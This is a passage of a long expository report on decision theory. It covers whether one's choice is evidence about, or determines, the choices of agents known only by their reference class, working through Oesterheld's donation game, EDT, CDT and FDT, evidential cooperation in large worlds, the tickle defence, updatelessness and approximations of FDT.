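# Correlated decisions with agents known only by their class

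## What does it mean to know another agent only by its class, and why might my choice bear on its choice?

This report deals with choices whose result depends on a counterpart, meaning another agent that the chooser can neither contact nor affect causally. The chooser knows the counterpart only by a description that would fit many agents, such as "a rational person" or "someone who thinks about strange decision problems as I do". The description, together with all the agents who fit it, is the counterpart's reference class. Decision theorists disagree about whether the chooser's own choice is evidence about what such a counterpart will choose, and about whether the chooser should act on that evidence if it is.

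Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) uses a simple game of this kind, the donation game. An organiser writes to 20 people, who may not communicate, and asks each to reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect). Sending C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19 players, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's own. Each player cares only about her own payoff. If everyone cooperates, each player receives 19 × $2 = $38, and if everyone defects, each receives $5. A player who defects while all the others cooperate receives $43, and one who cooperates alone receives nothing. Whatever the other 19 do, a player receives $5 more by sending D than by sending C.

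This is a many-player form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested the two-player game on two colleagues in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts. Flood and Dresher's colleagues played a hundred rounds, so either could punish or reward the other for earlier moves. The donation game is one-shot, so nobody can retaliate or build a reputation, and the letter is the only information a player has.

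Oesterheld gives the letter two endings. In one, the organiser says he picked all the players for their rationality and for deciding correctly in odd situations like this one. In the other, he says they all think in similar ways about odd decision problems. With either ending, the reader learns about the 19 strangers only that they belong to a certain class. She belongs to it too, so her own choice might be a guide to theirs.

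Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation in *Scientific American* in 1983. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints the column, along with the letter he had sent to twenty friends, fourteen of whom defected. He reasons that if logic determines an answer, everyone who reasons well must reach it, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country who divide 507 by 13 will both write 39. A player does not yet know whether the answer is to cooperate or defect, but she knows that all the players will give the same answer, so either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. She prefers that everyone cooperates, so she cooperates. Hofstadter uses the term "superrationality" for cooperating because similar reasoners will reach the same conclusion. In his strict definition, the players must be rational, count on each other to be rational, count on each other to count on it, and so on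 without end.

The argument works only if there is a single correct answer and the players find it. A player who already believes that D is the rational answer can accept that all the players will choose alike, send D, and expect 19 more D's. The ending about similarity doesn't assume that the players are right about anything, so it also covers people who make similar mistakes, a possibility that Lewis (1979) raises in a footnote to *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity, partly because there is seldom an authority to certify that a group of strangers is rational. But similarity comes in degrees, and a player who relies on it has to judge how similar the players are.

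### Exact copies and three decision theories

Even a perfect correlation between the players is a reason to cooperate only under some decision theories. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose by what her act would cause. The probability of an outcome may depend on the act, but the theory takes this dependence to be causal and not merely evidential, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that leads her to expect the best outcome, given that she performs it, so every correlation between her act and the world counts, whatever its source. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a newer proposal, she should treat her choice as the output of a decision algorithm and choose as if she were setting that output wherever the algorithm runs.

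*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares CDT, EDT and FDT on a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. An agent and her twin are in separate rooms and know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. An agent who follows CDT defects, because she cannot affect her twin's choice and defecting pays $1,000 more whichever choice her twin makes. Her twin does the same, and each receives $1,000. An agent who follows EDT cooperates, because her cooperation is evidence that her twin cooperates too. An agent who follows FDT also cooperates, because she reasons that she and her twin are computing the same function, which cannot return different outputs for the same input.

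The clearest case is an exact copy. Oesterheld imagines a donation game in which the other 19 players are atom-for-atom duplicates of the first, deciding deterministically in identical surroundings, so no two of them can answer differently. The argument for defecting compares what a player gets from C and from D while the others' replies stay fixed, but half of the outcomes in that comparison cannot occur. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, makes the same point with a universe whose two halves mirror each other. A man who throws a stone does not cause his double's stone to fly, because the double throws it himself, but by throwing he can ensure that the double throws. Leslie insists that the man does more than acquire evidence about the double, because if he were to throw, the double really would throw too.

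Lewis holds that defecting is rational however alike the two players are, and however certain they are of choosing alike, because each would still have been $1,000 better off by defecting. The case of an exact copy removes all doubt about the strength of the correlation, but it leaves open whether a correlation without causation is a reason to act. Anyone who agrees with Lewis that it isn't will also find no reason to cooperate with members of a looser class.

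Someone who cooperates with an exact copy seems to have little reason to stop at the first small difference. Oesterheld's near copies have lost a childhood memory, play better basketball, or read the letter in another typeface. These differences don't affect the reasoning about C and D, so the correlation should remain almost as strong. It weakens as the differences accumulate and begin to affect the reasoning itself. The recipient of a letter that mentions only rationality or similarity can't tell how much the others' reasoning differs from their own. Oesterheld admits that if he received such a letter, he would not think of his decision as determining the others' with near certainty, though he would cooperate in some circumstances.

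### How much influence is enough

We can measure the strength of the correlation using the probabilities of a player who has not yet decided whether to cooperate. Let p be the probability she gives to a particular fellow player cooperating if she cooperates, and let q be the probability she gives to him cooperating if she defects. Her evidential influence over him is the difference, c = p − q. "Influence" has no causal meaning here. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* uses the same quantity, expressed as the percentage-point increase in the chance that the other party cooperates.

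In the donation game, with the same p and q for each of the other 19 players, sending C has an expected payoff of 19 × $2 × p, or $38p. Sending D has an expected payoff of $38q + $5. A player who follows EDT should therefore cooperate when

38p > 38q + 5, that is, when 38c > 5, or c > 0.13 (approximately).

The same condition can be stated as a head count. A player who cooperates gives up $5 and gains $2 for each additional cooperator, so she must expect at least 2.5 more cooperators among the 19 if she cooperates than if she doesn't.

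In the twins' dilemma, c can be far smaller. Cooperating has an expected payoff of $1,000,000p and defecting $1,000,000q + $1,000, so c need only exceed 0.001. Lewis reaches the same threshold by treating the prisoner's dilemma as a version of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take a visible $1,000 and will find $1,000,000 in a closed box only if a predictor foresaw that she would decline the $1,000. He measures the link by its average reliability, which is the probability that choice and prediction match, averaged over the cases where she takes the $1,000 and where she declines it. Evidential expected value favours declining when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With these prizes the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than chance. Since average reliability equals (1 + c)/2, this condition is equivalent to c > 0.001. Leslie,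 unlike Lewis, would act on such a link. He says that he could have strong reasons to cooperate with a computer replica of himself that went wrong 8% of the time, which corresponds to a c of 0.84. He also says that he could have good grounds to cooperate with an actor who tried to imitate him, even if the actor made mistakes 49% of the time, a c of 0.02. The actor's link to him is causal, but Leslie treats the two cases as parallel.

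No single degree of similarity is enough in general. Suppose a player puts her influence over each counterpart at 0.05. That influence is worth $50,000 to her in the twins' dilemma, where she forgoes $1,000 by cooperating, but only $1.90 in the donation game, where she gives up $5. Finnveden's simplest example has a higher threshold. Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3, so the influence has to exceed one third, and at 0.5 each expects to gain 50 cents. As Lewis notes, a large enough r removes the conflict, and every theory then recommends defection. The threshold also depends on the number of counterparts. With 200 players in the donation game instead of 20, it would fall from 0.13 to about 0.013, provided that the player's influence over each of them stayed the same.

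These thresholds are simple because defecting brings the same extra sum whatever the others do. In Hofstadter's original letter, the extra sum depended on the other player's choice. Two players received $3 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected, while a lone defector received $5 and the partner nothing. Defecting therefore gains $1 against a defector and $2 against a cooperator, and the condition for cooperating becomes 3c > 1 + q. The required influence is between a third and a half, depending on how many of the others the player expects to cooperate if she defects. If she expects more than half of them to cooperate, no amount of influence makes cooperating the better choice.

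c is different from the plain probability that others will cooperate. A player who is 90% sure that each of the others will cooperate, regardless of what she does, has a c of zero and should defect according to every theory. One of Hofstadter's correspondents, Scott Buresh, was inclined to cooperate about a third of the time. Assuming he was typical, he predicted six or seven cooperators, worked out his best reply and defected. Hofstadter objects that this kind of calculation favours defection whatever number goes into it. Buresh had used his own wavering as evidence about the others, but then treated his final decision as having no bearing on theirs.

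c describes a correlation in the beliefs of someone who does not yet know what either agent will do. In the donation game, that person is the player herself, before she decides. An observer could not read c off a record of past games as a frequency. Oesterheld points out that if two similar agents made the same decision in every game, the record would show no correlation, because neither choice ever varied.

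### From the letter to a large universe

Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little between people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. He applies it instead to agents too far away for any contact. This proposal, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), starts from the premise that the universe is vast, perhaps infinite, and holds many agents who think about such problems much as some humans do but have other values. Oesterheld describes an agent who cares only about reducing suffering, in a place where little suffering remains. She can add 1 unit to what she values, or 100 units to what distant agents with other aims value. Somewhere else, an agent devoted to art and interestingness has nearly exhausted the opportunities for both, but could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If the two think alike,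 the first agent's generosity is evidence of the second's, and each may gain more than she gives up. Finnveden describes ECL as based on the thought that taking one action raises the probability that a different actor takes an analogous one. No organiser vouches for the other agents in ECL, so an agent must describe her counterparts herself and judge how much that description implies about what they will do.

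### Evidence and determination

Someone who knows a counterpart only by its class has to ask whether her choice is evidence about what members of that class do, and she may also ask whether it determines what they do. These questions can have different answers when she knows only the class, but both answers are yes when the counterpart is an exact copy of her, and EDT and FDT then recommend the same act.

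Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with two cases. In the first, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe receive the sum 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be confident that the other shows it too, because both compute the same function. This is logical dependence, which their broader term "subjunctive dependence" covers along with ordinary causal dependence. In the second case, set in an imaginary world, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Deciding to smoke is then evidence of cancer, but the cancer does not depend on the outcome of the smoker's reasoning. On their account, an agent following EDT abstains and one following FDT smokes.

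The same split can arise in the donation game. Suppose the organiser recruited all 20 players from one extended family with an inherited impulse to give. A player who finds herself sending C then has some evidence that her relatives will too, and her c might well exceed 0.13. EDT would count that in favour of cooperating. FDT would not, if the trait, like the lesion, affects choices without passing through any reasoning that the relatives share. "Thinks about odd decision problems as I do" seems a better basis for logical dependence, since it describes the reasoning itself, but it is a much weaker condition than "runs the same algorithm". *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper in defence of FDT, lets the twin run only a close approximation of the agent's algorithm, and concedes that a full statement of the theory will need an account of similarity between algorithms.

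Uncertainty about logical dependence can also be expressed in terms of c. If a player thinks there is a 14% chance that a given counterpart is running the same computation as her, and that otherwise his choice is unrelated to hers, her influence over him is 0.14, just enough to justify cooperating in the donation game. An inherited impulse could produce the same 0.14. Under EDT, either case gives her a reason to cooperate, but under FDT only the shared computation does.

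## How much does one member's choice reveal about the rest of the class, and what does further knowledge do to it?

A player who knows 19 strangers only by their class doesn't know how common cooperation is in that class. How much she learns about this from her own choice depends on how unsure she was beforehand. Oesterheld imagines someone who thinks that roughly 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered cooperating across the universe decide to do it, and who then learns that a random such agent cooperates. He expects this person to raise the estimate, if only slightly, by an amount that depends on how confident they were in it. A simple statistical model can quantify this change.

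### An illustrative model

Suppose that every member of the class cooperates with the same unknown probability, θ, and that the members choose independently given θ. The player counts herself as one more member. Her beliefs about the members are then exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two members would leave those beliefs unchanged. She represents her uncertainty about θ with a Beta(a, b) distribution, which is roughly equivalent to having already seen a members cooperate and b members defect, so her estimate of θ is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution, treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Real beliefs about a class may not have this shape, so the figures that follow are only illustrations.

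If the player cooperates, she adds one cooperator to her tally, and the probability that any other member cooperates becomes p = (a + 1)/(a + b + 1). If she defects, she adds one defector, and it becomes q = a/(a + b + 1). Her evidential influence is the difference:

c = p − q = 1/(a + b + 1).

Now suppose she has first observed n other members, of whom k cooperated. Her distribution becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The two parameters add up to a + b + n whatever k is, so

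c = 1/(a + b + n + 1).

Under the uniform prior and with no observations, c is 1/3, well above the 0.13 needed to justify cooperating in the donation game. If the player cooperates, she can expect 6.3 more cooperators among the other 19 than if she defects. They are worth $12.67 to her, more than the $5 she gives up by cooperating. If she has seen the replies of five people from the same class who played earlier, c falls to 1/8. She can then expect only 2.4 more cooperators if she cooperates, worth $4.75, so she should defect. The value of c is the same whether those five people all cooperated or all defected. If the people she observes are among her 19 fellow players, four observations are enough to make defecting the better choice, because there are also fewer players whose choices she has yet to learn.

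Anyone who has read Hofstadter's column has made 20 observations of this kind, one for each of his friends. A reader who began with the uniform prior, and who regards those friends as members of her own class, now has a c of 1/23 and should defect in the donation game. With the payoffs in Hofstadter's letter, she should have defected even before reading the results, because cooperating required 3c > 1 + q and the uniform prior makes both c and q equal to 1/3. In the twins' dilemma, c need only exceed 0.001, so she could observe 996 members and still have reason to cooperate.

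The sum a + b measures how confident the player is, not how much cooperation she expects. Players with a Beta(50, 50) prior and players with a uniform prior both expect half the class to cooperate, but c is only about 0.01 for the first group. If a and b are both close to zero, c is close to 1, and the player is nearly certain that the members all choose alike but has no idea which way. Hofstadter thought rational players should see one another like this. Oesterheld's 0.1% could also come from very different priors. Beta(1, 999) and Beta(0.01, 9.99) both give that estimate, but learning of one cooperator raises it to 0.2% under the first and 9% under the second.

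For any other distribution over θ with mean μ, the same reasoning gives c = Var(θ)/(μ(1 − μ)). In the Beta model, each observation of another member lowers c, but under other distributions an observation can raise it. Suppose a player is 95% sure that members of the class cooperate 10% of the time, and otherwise thinks they cooperate 90% of the time. Her c is 0.25. If she sees one member defect, it drops to 0.04, but if she sees one cooperate, it rises to 0.61, because she has become much less sure what kind of class she is in. The average of these two values, weighted by how likely she thought each observation was, is 0.12, so she should expect an observation to weaken the correlation even though it might strengthen it.

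In all these examples c is positive. It would be negative if a player's cooperation were evidence that the others defect, but Oesterheld points out that in a large group this effect must be small on average. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. Scoring cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, he shows that the average covariance between pairs of n agents can't fall below −1/(4(n − 1)). For 20 players that is about −0.013, while the upper limit is 0.25. A player's cooperation could still be strong evidence that the others defect, but only if she had some reason to think herself unusual.

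### The devious postal worker

Oesterheld illustrates how knowledge destroys a correlation with a story about a postal worker. You have received the letter about the donation game, written a C on a postcard and taken it to the post office, where the worker recognises the game. The organiser has been running it in the area for years, and the postal staff used to bet on the replies. They became almost perfect at predicting them, even for first-time players. When betting grew dull, they began telling each player what the others would do, and after some adjustment their predictions became nearly flawless again. The worker tells you that 18 of your 19 fellow players will defect and one will cooperate, then hands back the card with a pen in case you want to change your choice.

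If you trust this prediction far more than anything you could infer from your own choice, you expect about the same number of cooperators whether you send C or D. Your influence is then close to zero, and switching from C to D gets you $7 instead of $2. But the other players have all heard something similar and reasoned the same way, which is why most of them defect. They would have defected even if the worker had told each of them that everyone else was cooperating, since defecting would still have paid $5 more. Each player gains by using the information, but they would all be better off if nobody had it. Oesterheld refines Paul Almond's remark that "lack of knowledge is power" to "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

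A player's decision can therefore be correlated with a counterpart's when she has only a vague description of the counterpart, but a detailed description would remove the correlation. With only the organiser's letter, she is unsure what people like her do, so her own decision is evidence about it. Once she has the postal worker's forecast, she already knows what they will do, and her decision tells her nothing more. She may also be able to predict the others without the worker's help. Oesterheld suspects that some people defect in such games because they understand human psychology well enough to guess what the others will do.

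### Is the player a typical member?

The Beta model treats the player's choice as a draw from the class, but she may doubt that it is. Let t be the probability that it is, and suppose that otherwise her choice is unrelated to the other members' choices but just as likely to be C. Her influence is then t/(a + b + 1). Under the uniform prior, t must be at least 0.4 for cooperation to be worthwhile in the donation game.

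People tend to take their own preferences as a sign of what others prefer, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a book-length defence of EDT, Ahmed argues that this need not be irrational, despite the name. A person who knows nothing else about a group learns something from a sample of one. But the player isn't quite in that position, because although she knows the others only from a single sentence in a letter, she knows a great deal about herself, including the considerations moving her towards one answer or the other.

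Oesterheld's rule for such cases is that an agent who acts only for reason X learns nothing from this about people who don't know or care about X. If Anna bandages her injured right arm to stop the bleeding, she gains no evidence that people in general are about to bandage things, or that someone with an injured left arm will bandage their right arm. Likewise, a player who cooperates on superrational grounds learns nothing about what the other 19 players will do if they are known for making fun of superrationality.

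This makes the useful part of a class smaller than its description suggests. Suppose the player's influence is 1/3 over those who give superrational arguments some weight, and zero over everyone else. She needs 2.5 additional cooperators to justify sending C, so at least eight of the 19 must give those arguments some weight. A fuller model would place this smaller class inside the larger one and treat her choice as evidence about both.

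The rule also blocks an attempt to exploit the correlation. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would like everyone to adopt the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Dennis wants to be the one exception, but the other players have no interest in making him the exception. If they resemble him, each will want to be the exception herself, so his defection is evidence that they will defect too.

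### Knowing one's own reasons

Philosophers have studied this kind of self-knowledge mainly in medical Newcomb problems, of which the smoking lesion is the best-known example. Oesterheld discusses another, which Yudkowsky devised. One study finds that about 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against about 10% of people who don't. A second study finds that most gum-chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and gives these death rates:

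| | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% | 11% |

Chewing gum lowers the risk of abscesses whether or not a person has the gene, but carriers are more prone to abscesses and more inclined to chew. A person's decision to chew therefore seems to be evidence that she carries the gene. Under a simple application of EDT, she would give up gum, which would only raise her risk. Critics have long used cases like this to argue against EDT, and if the argument works, it also casts doubt on cooperating because of a correlation.

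The standard reply is the tickle defence. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sets it out using a version of the smoking lesion with a gene instead of a lesion. The gene presumably leads people to smoke by giving them an urge, and a person can tell whether she has the urge. If she does, she probably has the gene, and if not, she probably doesn't. Either way, she has this evidence before she decides, and her decision adds nothing to it. The urge screens off the correlation, so EDT lets her smoke, or in the other case chew gum.

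Oesterheld compares the gum-chewer's decision to a wet lawn. Wet grass is usually a sign of rain, but not to someone who knows the sprinkler has been on. The people in the first study presumably chewed gum because they felt like it. If someone has read both studies and reasoned about them, her choice has a different explanation, so it is weak evidence about her genes.

Ellery Eells extended the defence to cases with no noticeable urge. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Eells assumed a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If she knows what she believes and desires, she already has all the information about the common cause that she could get from her act. Eells called this knowledge a metatickle. He and Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, hoped that it would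 bring EDT into line with CDT even in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes would then be rational under both theories.

That would make the defence too strong for anyone who wants to cooperate with members of a class. Jeffrey himself pointed out that once a prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma has finished deliberating and knows which option he prefers, he knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as he will after acting. In the earlier example of the 20 relatives with an inherited impulse to give, a player with a uniform prior who notices the impulse in herself raises her estimate of the share of the others who will cooperate from a half to two thirds. But she learns this from the impulse, before she has replied. If the impulse is the only thing connecting her choice with theirs, her c is now zero, and under EDT she should send D.

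Whether the same happens among people who merely think alike depends on what they have in common. A player can notice an impulse at the start, but she can't know what conclusion she will reach until she has reasoned her way to it. Oesterheld holds that logical dependence links similar reasoners, so we can ignore medical correlations without ignoring the correlation between such reasoners. Ahmed reaches a similar result within EDT. He accepts the tickle defence in medical cases but allows that two prisoners may resemble each other in how they reason as well as in what they want. The only realistic Newcomb problems he accepts are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and he holds that EDT recommends cooperation in them.

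Even a correlation between ways of reasoning might fade as a player sees where her reasoning is heading. Brian Skyrms modelled this in Newcomb's problem. While the player is undecided, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so she leans towards one box. The more certain she becomes of what she will do, the weaker this evidence becomes, until it no longer justifies giving up the visible $1,000 and she begins to lean back towards taking both boxes. In many versions of the model, she settles at being almost, but never completely, sure that she will take one box.

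Huttegger thinks that a rational agent would not stop there. In his model, she keeps learning about her own attitudes even when the two options look equally good, the correlation keeps shrinking, and she eventually takes both boxes. He admits that the correlation may not disappear, because an agent who believes that a predictor knows more than she does about how she decides will find her act informative to the end. He describes such an agent as lacking "integrity", because she thinks that something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule affects her choice. In the donation game, this would mean that a player's influence survives her deliberation only if she and the others share something about how they decide that she can't see in herself. A defender of superrationality can answer that the player makes her choice by deliberating, and that the outcome is still open while she does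 so.

The tickle defence also assumes a lot of self-knowledge. Lewis objected that it shows only that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem, while decision theory should also guide partly rational people who don't quite know how strong their desires are. Schwarz doubts that even full rationality requires such knowledge, since an agent can reliably choose the best option without being able to say what she wants. In his smoking case, the gene causes a desire to smoke so strong that carriers prefer smoking with cancer to abstaining without it. You don't have the gene, but you don't know that. If you abstain, you can be confident that you lack it, so EDT tells you to abstain for the sake of the good news. Schwarz isn't entirely sure that the case is coherent.

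An advocate of EDT therefore faces a tradeoff in how much self-knowledge to assume. If people know their motives poorly, medical cases remain a problem for the theory, but influence over a class is easier to preserve. If they know their motives well, the medical cases are no longer a problem, but the influence remains only where it comes from the reasoning itself. The second position seems better for someone who wants to cooperate with reasoners like herself, and it excludes classes defined by shared temperament.

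### Choosing before the news

The postal worker's forecast doesn't involve the player's motives, so that case needs a different remedy. Suppose the player had decided, before going to the post office, to send C whatever anyone told her. If the other players think as she does, her decision is evidence that they have made the same one, and a forecast that they will defect can no longer cause them to defect. Updatelessness makes this a general rule. When an updateless agent receives new information, she follows the policy she would have committed herself to beforehand, rather than choosing the act that now looks best. She still responds to what she learns. In Oesterheld's example, she throws away a foul-tasting apple because that is what she would have planned to do with one.

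The cost of being updateless is clearest in counterfactual mugging. A perfectly trustworthy predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks an agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. If the coin then lands tails, an updateless agent still hands over $100, knowing that she will get nothing for it. Likewise, in the post office she sends C and expects $2 when she could have had $7. Her policy was good only if the other players' policies were correlated with hers, and otherwise she has given up $5 for nothing.

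Oesterheld's main argument for updatelessness is that an agent who already takes non-causal correlations into account would want to commit to it in advance. A follower of CDT would commit herself in fewer cases. If she knew that someone would copy her tonight and make her play the donation game against the copies tomorrow, she would want to become a cooperator today, because her copies would inherit the change. She would have no such reason to cooperate with agents who already exist elsewhere.

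In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden disputes that a follower of EDT would choose to become updateless in the usual sense. In his example, Alice and Bob each appoint a successor to play a game in which either successor can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Each can appoint a successor that always defects or an updateless one that maximises expected payoff under its appointer's prior beliefs. Alice is almost certain that two updateless successors would choose alike, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob appoints one. Her updateless successor would therefore cooperate, paying $1 for a 50% chance of $10. But Alice also believes that her own choice of successor is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what his successor will do. She therefore expects that appointing a cooperating successor would only lose her $1, so she appoints the defector.

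Finnveden concludes that an agent following EDT wants her successor to help the agents with whom she was correlated when she appointed it, not those with whom the successor is correlated. This commitment is narrower than full updatelessness. It would protect a correlation that existed before the postal worker spoke, but it wouldn't create one. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results on when agents following several versions of updateless decision theory preserve their properties over time, which bears on whether they would remain updateless.

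### When to look for evidence

Finnveden finds that it depends on the kind of information whether followers of EDT have reason to avoid learning about their counterparts for fear of destroying a useful correlation. He sets aside any observation correlated with an agent's own action and considers only evidence about how strongly the agents' choices are correlated, such as whether Bob uses an algorithm like Alice's. Such evidence can raise or lower Alice's estimate of her influence, but the average of the possible new estimates equals the old one.

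In the earlier game, where Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3, each should pay only if their influence over the other is above one third. Suppose a test can reveal whether that influence is 0.5 or 0.1, and they consider both results equally likely. Without the test, the expected influence is 0.3, so neither should pay. If they both run the test and pay only when the result is 0.5, each gains an average of 25 cents, minus the cost of the test. Finnveden shows that in symmetrical cases like this, such evidence is always worth buying if it is cheap enough and could change the decision.

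Observing how other members of the class behave is different, because their choices are correlated with one's own. In the Beta model, a player who looks at five replies knows beforehand that her influence will fall from 1/3 to 1/8, whatever the replies are. If she can't commit to a choice first, she therefore has good reason to avoid learning what her fellow players chose, though she has good reason to find out whether they think as she does.

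Finnveden's results become stranger when influence runs in only one direction. Suppose Alice has some influence over Bob, Bob over Carol, and Carol over Alice, and each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice should send money to Carol. If she does, that is evidence that Bob, reasoning in the same way, sends money to Alice, who can influence him. Now suppose each influence is either total or zero, with equal probability, and the agents can pay 10 cents to find out which. Without any test, Alice expects to gain 50 cents. If she pays to learn whether she influences Bob, and sends money only if she does, her expected gain drops to 15 cents, because Bob is then likely to send money only if he influences Carol. If she instead pays to learn whether Carol influences her, it rises to 90 cents. Alice should therefore investigate who can influence her rather than whom she can influence.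 Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and still finds it puzzling.

Alice must leave out her own decision when she estimates Carol's influence on it. If she takes her decision as given, nothing Carol does can make it more or less likely, so Carol's influence appears to be zero. If everyone in the circle reasoned this way, nobody would send any money.

These results apply most directly to agents who can bind themselves to a policy before they learn anything. An ordinary follower of EDT, who decides afresh after each piece of news, has further reasons for caution. She may lose her correlation with agents she had wanted to help, a form of screening off that is also at issue in the debate over commitments between agents with different values. She may also learn too much about her own bargaining position. Suppose two agents each have an even chance of becoming powerful. Both might gain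 from agreeing that whichever one does will help the other. But if one learns, before committing, that she will be the powerful one, she no longer has a reason to take part.

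## If two agents both use a functional decision theory, does one's choice settle the other's?

If a player uses FDT and learns that her counterpart does too, she may not need to estimate how common cooperation is in the class, because her own choice might settle the counterpart's. Under FDT, it does if both are running the same algorithm. It is less clear whether two agents run the same algorithm just because they follow the same decision theory.

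### One node for two acts

In the twins' dilemma, an agent who follows FDT starts with a model of the world made up of a probability distribution and a graph. The graph's nodes are variables, and its arrows show which variables depend on which. Most nodes stand for physical events, but one stands for a mathematical fact, the output of FDT given her own model and observations. Arrows lead from that node to her act and to her twin's act.

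She considers each option by setting the node to that option and recalculating everything downstream of it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. When the node is set to C, both twins cooperate, and when it is set to D, both defect, so she cooperates. An agent who follows CDT does the same with the node for her physical act. No arrow leads from that node to the twin's act, so she defects.

FDT recommends cooperation here only because one node in the graph determines both acts. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given. They have no method for inferring from observation which events depend on which logical facts, and they call finding one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

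Their notation also implies that two agents can follow FDT without sharing a node, because each node belongs to a particular model of the world and a particular set of observations. In their treatment of the smoking lesion, an agent called Fiona doesn't know whether her utility function values smoking at $1,000 or at −$1. Her graph has a separate node for each utility function, although both nodes stand for outputs of FDT in the same situation. When she sets one node to "smoke", the other keeps its old probability. *Cheating Death in Damascus* likewise treats an agent as an algorithm "combined with credences and utilities". So by FDT's own standard, two agents who follow it but have different beliefs or aims may be running different computations.

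Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes write as if the label "FDT" were enough to link agents' choices. They imagine ten agents who each decide whether to spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth, and who each receive $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If everyone knows that the whole group follows CDT, they argue, nobody votes. In a group that follows FDT, each member sees that the others will reason as she does, so they all vote. But voting can make sense here without much dependence between the voters' choices. A member who thinks that each of the other nine will vote with an independent probability of 0.9 puts the chance of all nine voting at 39%. Her own vote is then worth about $387,000, so she should vote under CDT, EDT or FDT. In a prisoner's dilemma, confidence that the others will cooperate gives her no such reason to cooperate.

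### Agents who only approximate the theory

In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kollin (2022) argues that real agents hardly ever share a node. Nobody can run FDT exactly on a problem of realistic size. An agent who thinks FDT is correct might estimate expected values from random samples, approximate her probabilities and utilities, and use rules of thumb when planning becomes too hard. Another agent will probably make different compromises. Since an algorithm is a precise mathematical object, two approximations that differ at all are different algorithms, and the graph needs a node for each.

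In Kollin's graph, arrows lead from a node for the ideal theory to the two approximations, and from each approximation to one agent's act. When an agent sets her own approximation to C, this changes her act but not the ideal theory or the other agent's act, because an intervention changes only what lies downstream of it. The other agent is therefore equally likely to cooperate whatever she does, so she defects, as she would under CDT.

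Kollin compares her to a follower of CDT who believes any exact physical copy of herself is her. Such a person would cooperate with a perfect copy, but not if their rooms differed slightly in colour. Kollin also objects that *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives no reason why a close approximation of the agent's algorithm should be enough.

The dependence can remain in one direction if one agent bases their method on another's. Suppose Bob copies Alice's method and adds some noise. An arrow then leads from Alice's node to Bob's, so her output affects his but not the reverse.

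Two agents might also use exactly the same approximation, and a player's influence would then equal the probability she gives to such a match. Kollin thinks this probability would be too small, because there may be infinitely many ways of approximating a theory. It could still be large if most agents use the same few methods, but it is hard to see why a player should expect an exact match with more than 13% of the strangers in the donation game.

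Kollin proposes replacing the intervention with an ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks how likely the other is to cooperate given that her own algorithm outputs C. Because the two approximations have a common source, the output of one is evidence about the other's, so she may have reason to cooperate. Kollin therefore distinguishes the standard, causal-style version of FDT from a conditional version, and argues that the conditional version is better at securing cooperation between similar agents.

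The conditional version also has problems. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some supporters of FDT hope for such a version, but say they lack a formal definition of conditional probability that works when the condition is a false logical sentence. Kollin acknowledges the Troll Bridge problem, a logical version of the smoking lesion, which others think favours the causal-style version.

### How much correlation is left?

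A simple model shows how much evidence one approximation provides about another. Suppose the ideal theory's answer to the agents' problem is either C or D, and both agents consider the two equally likely. Each agent reaches the ideal answer with probability r, and given that answer, their errors are independent.

If one agent finds herself choosing C, the probability that C is the ideal answer rises from a half to r. The other agent then cooperates either because C is the ideal answer and he matches it, or because D is the ideal answer and he makes an error:

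p = r² + (1 − r)².

If she finds herself choosing D, the probability that he cooperates is

q = 2r(1 − r).

Her influence is the difference between them:

c = p − q = (2r − 1)².

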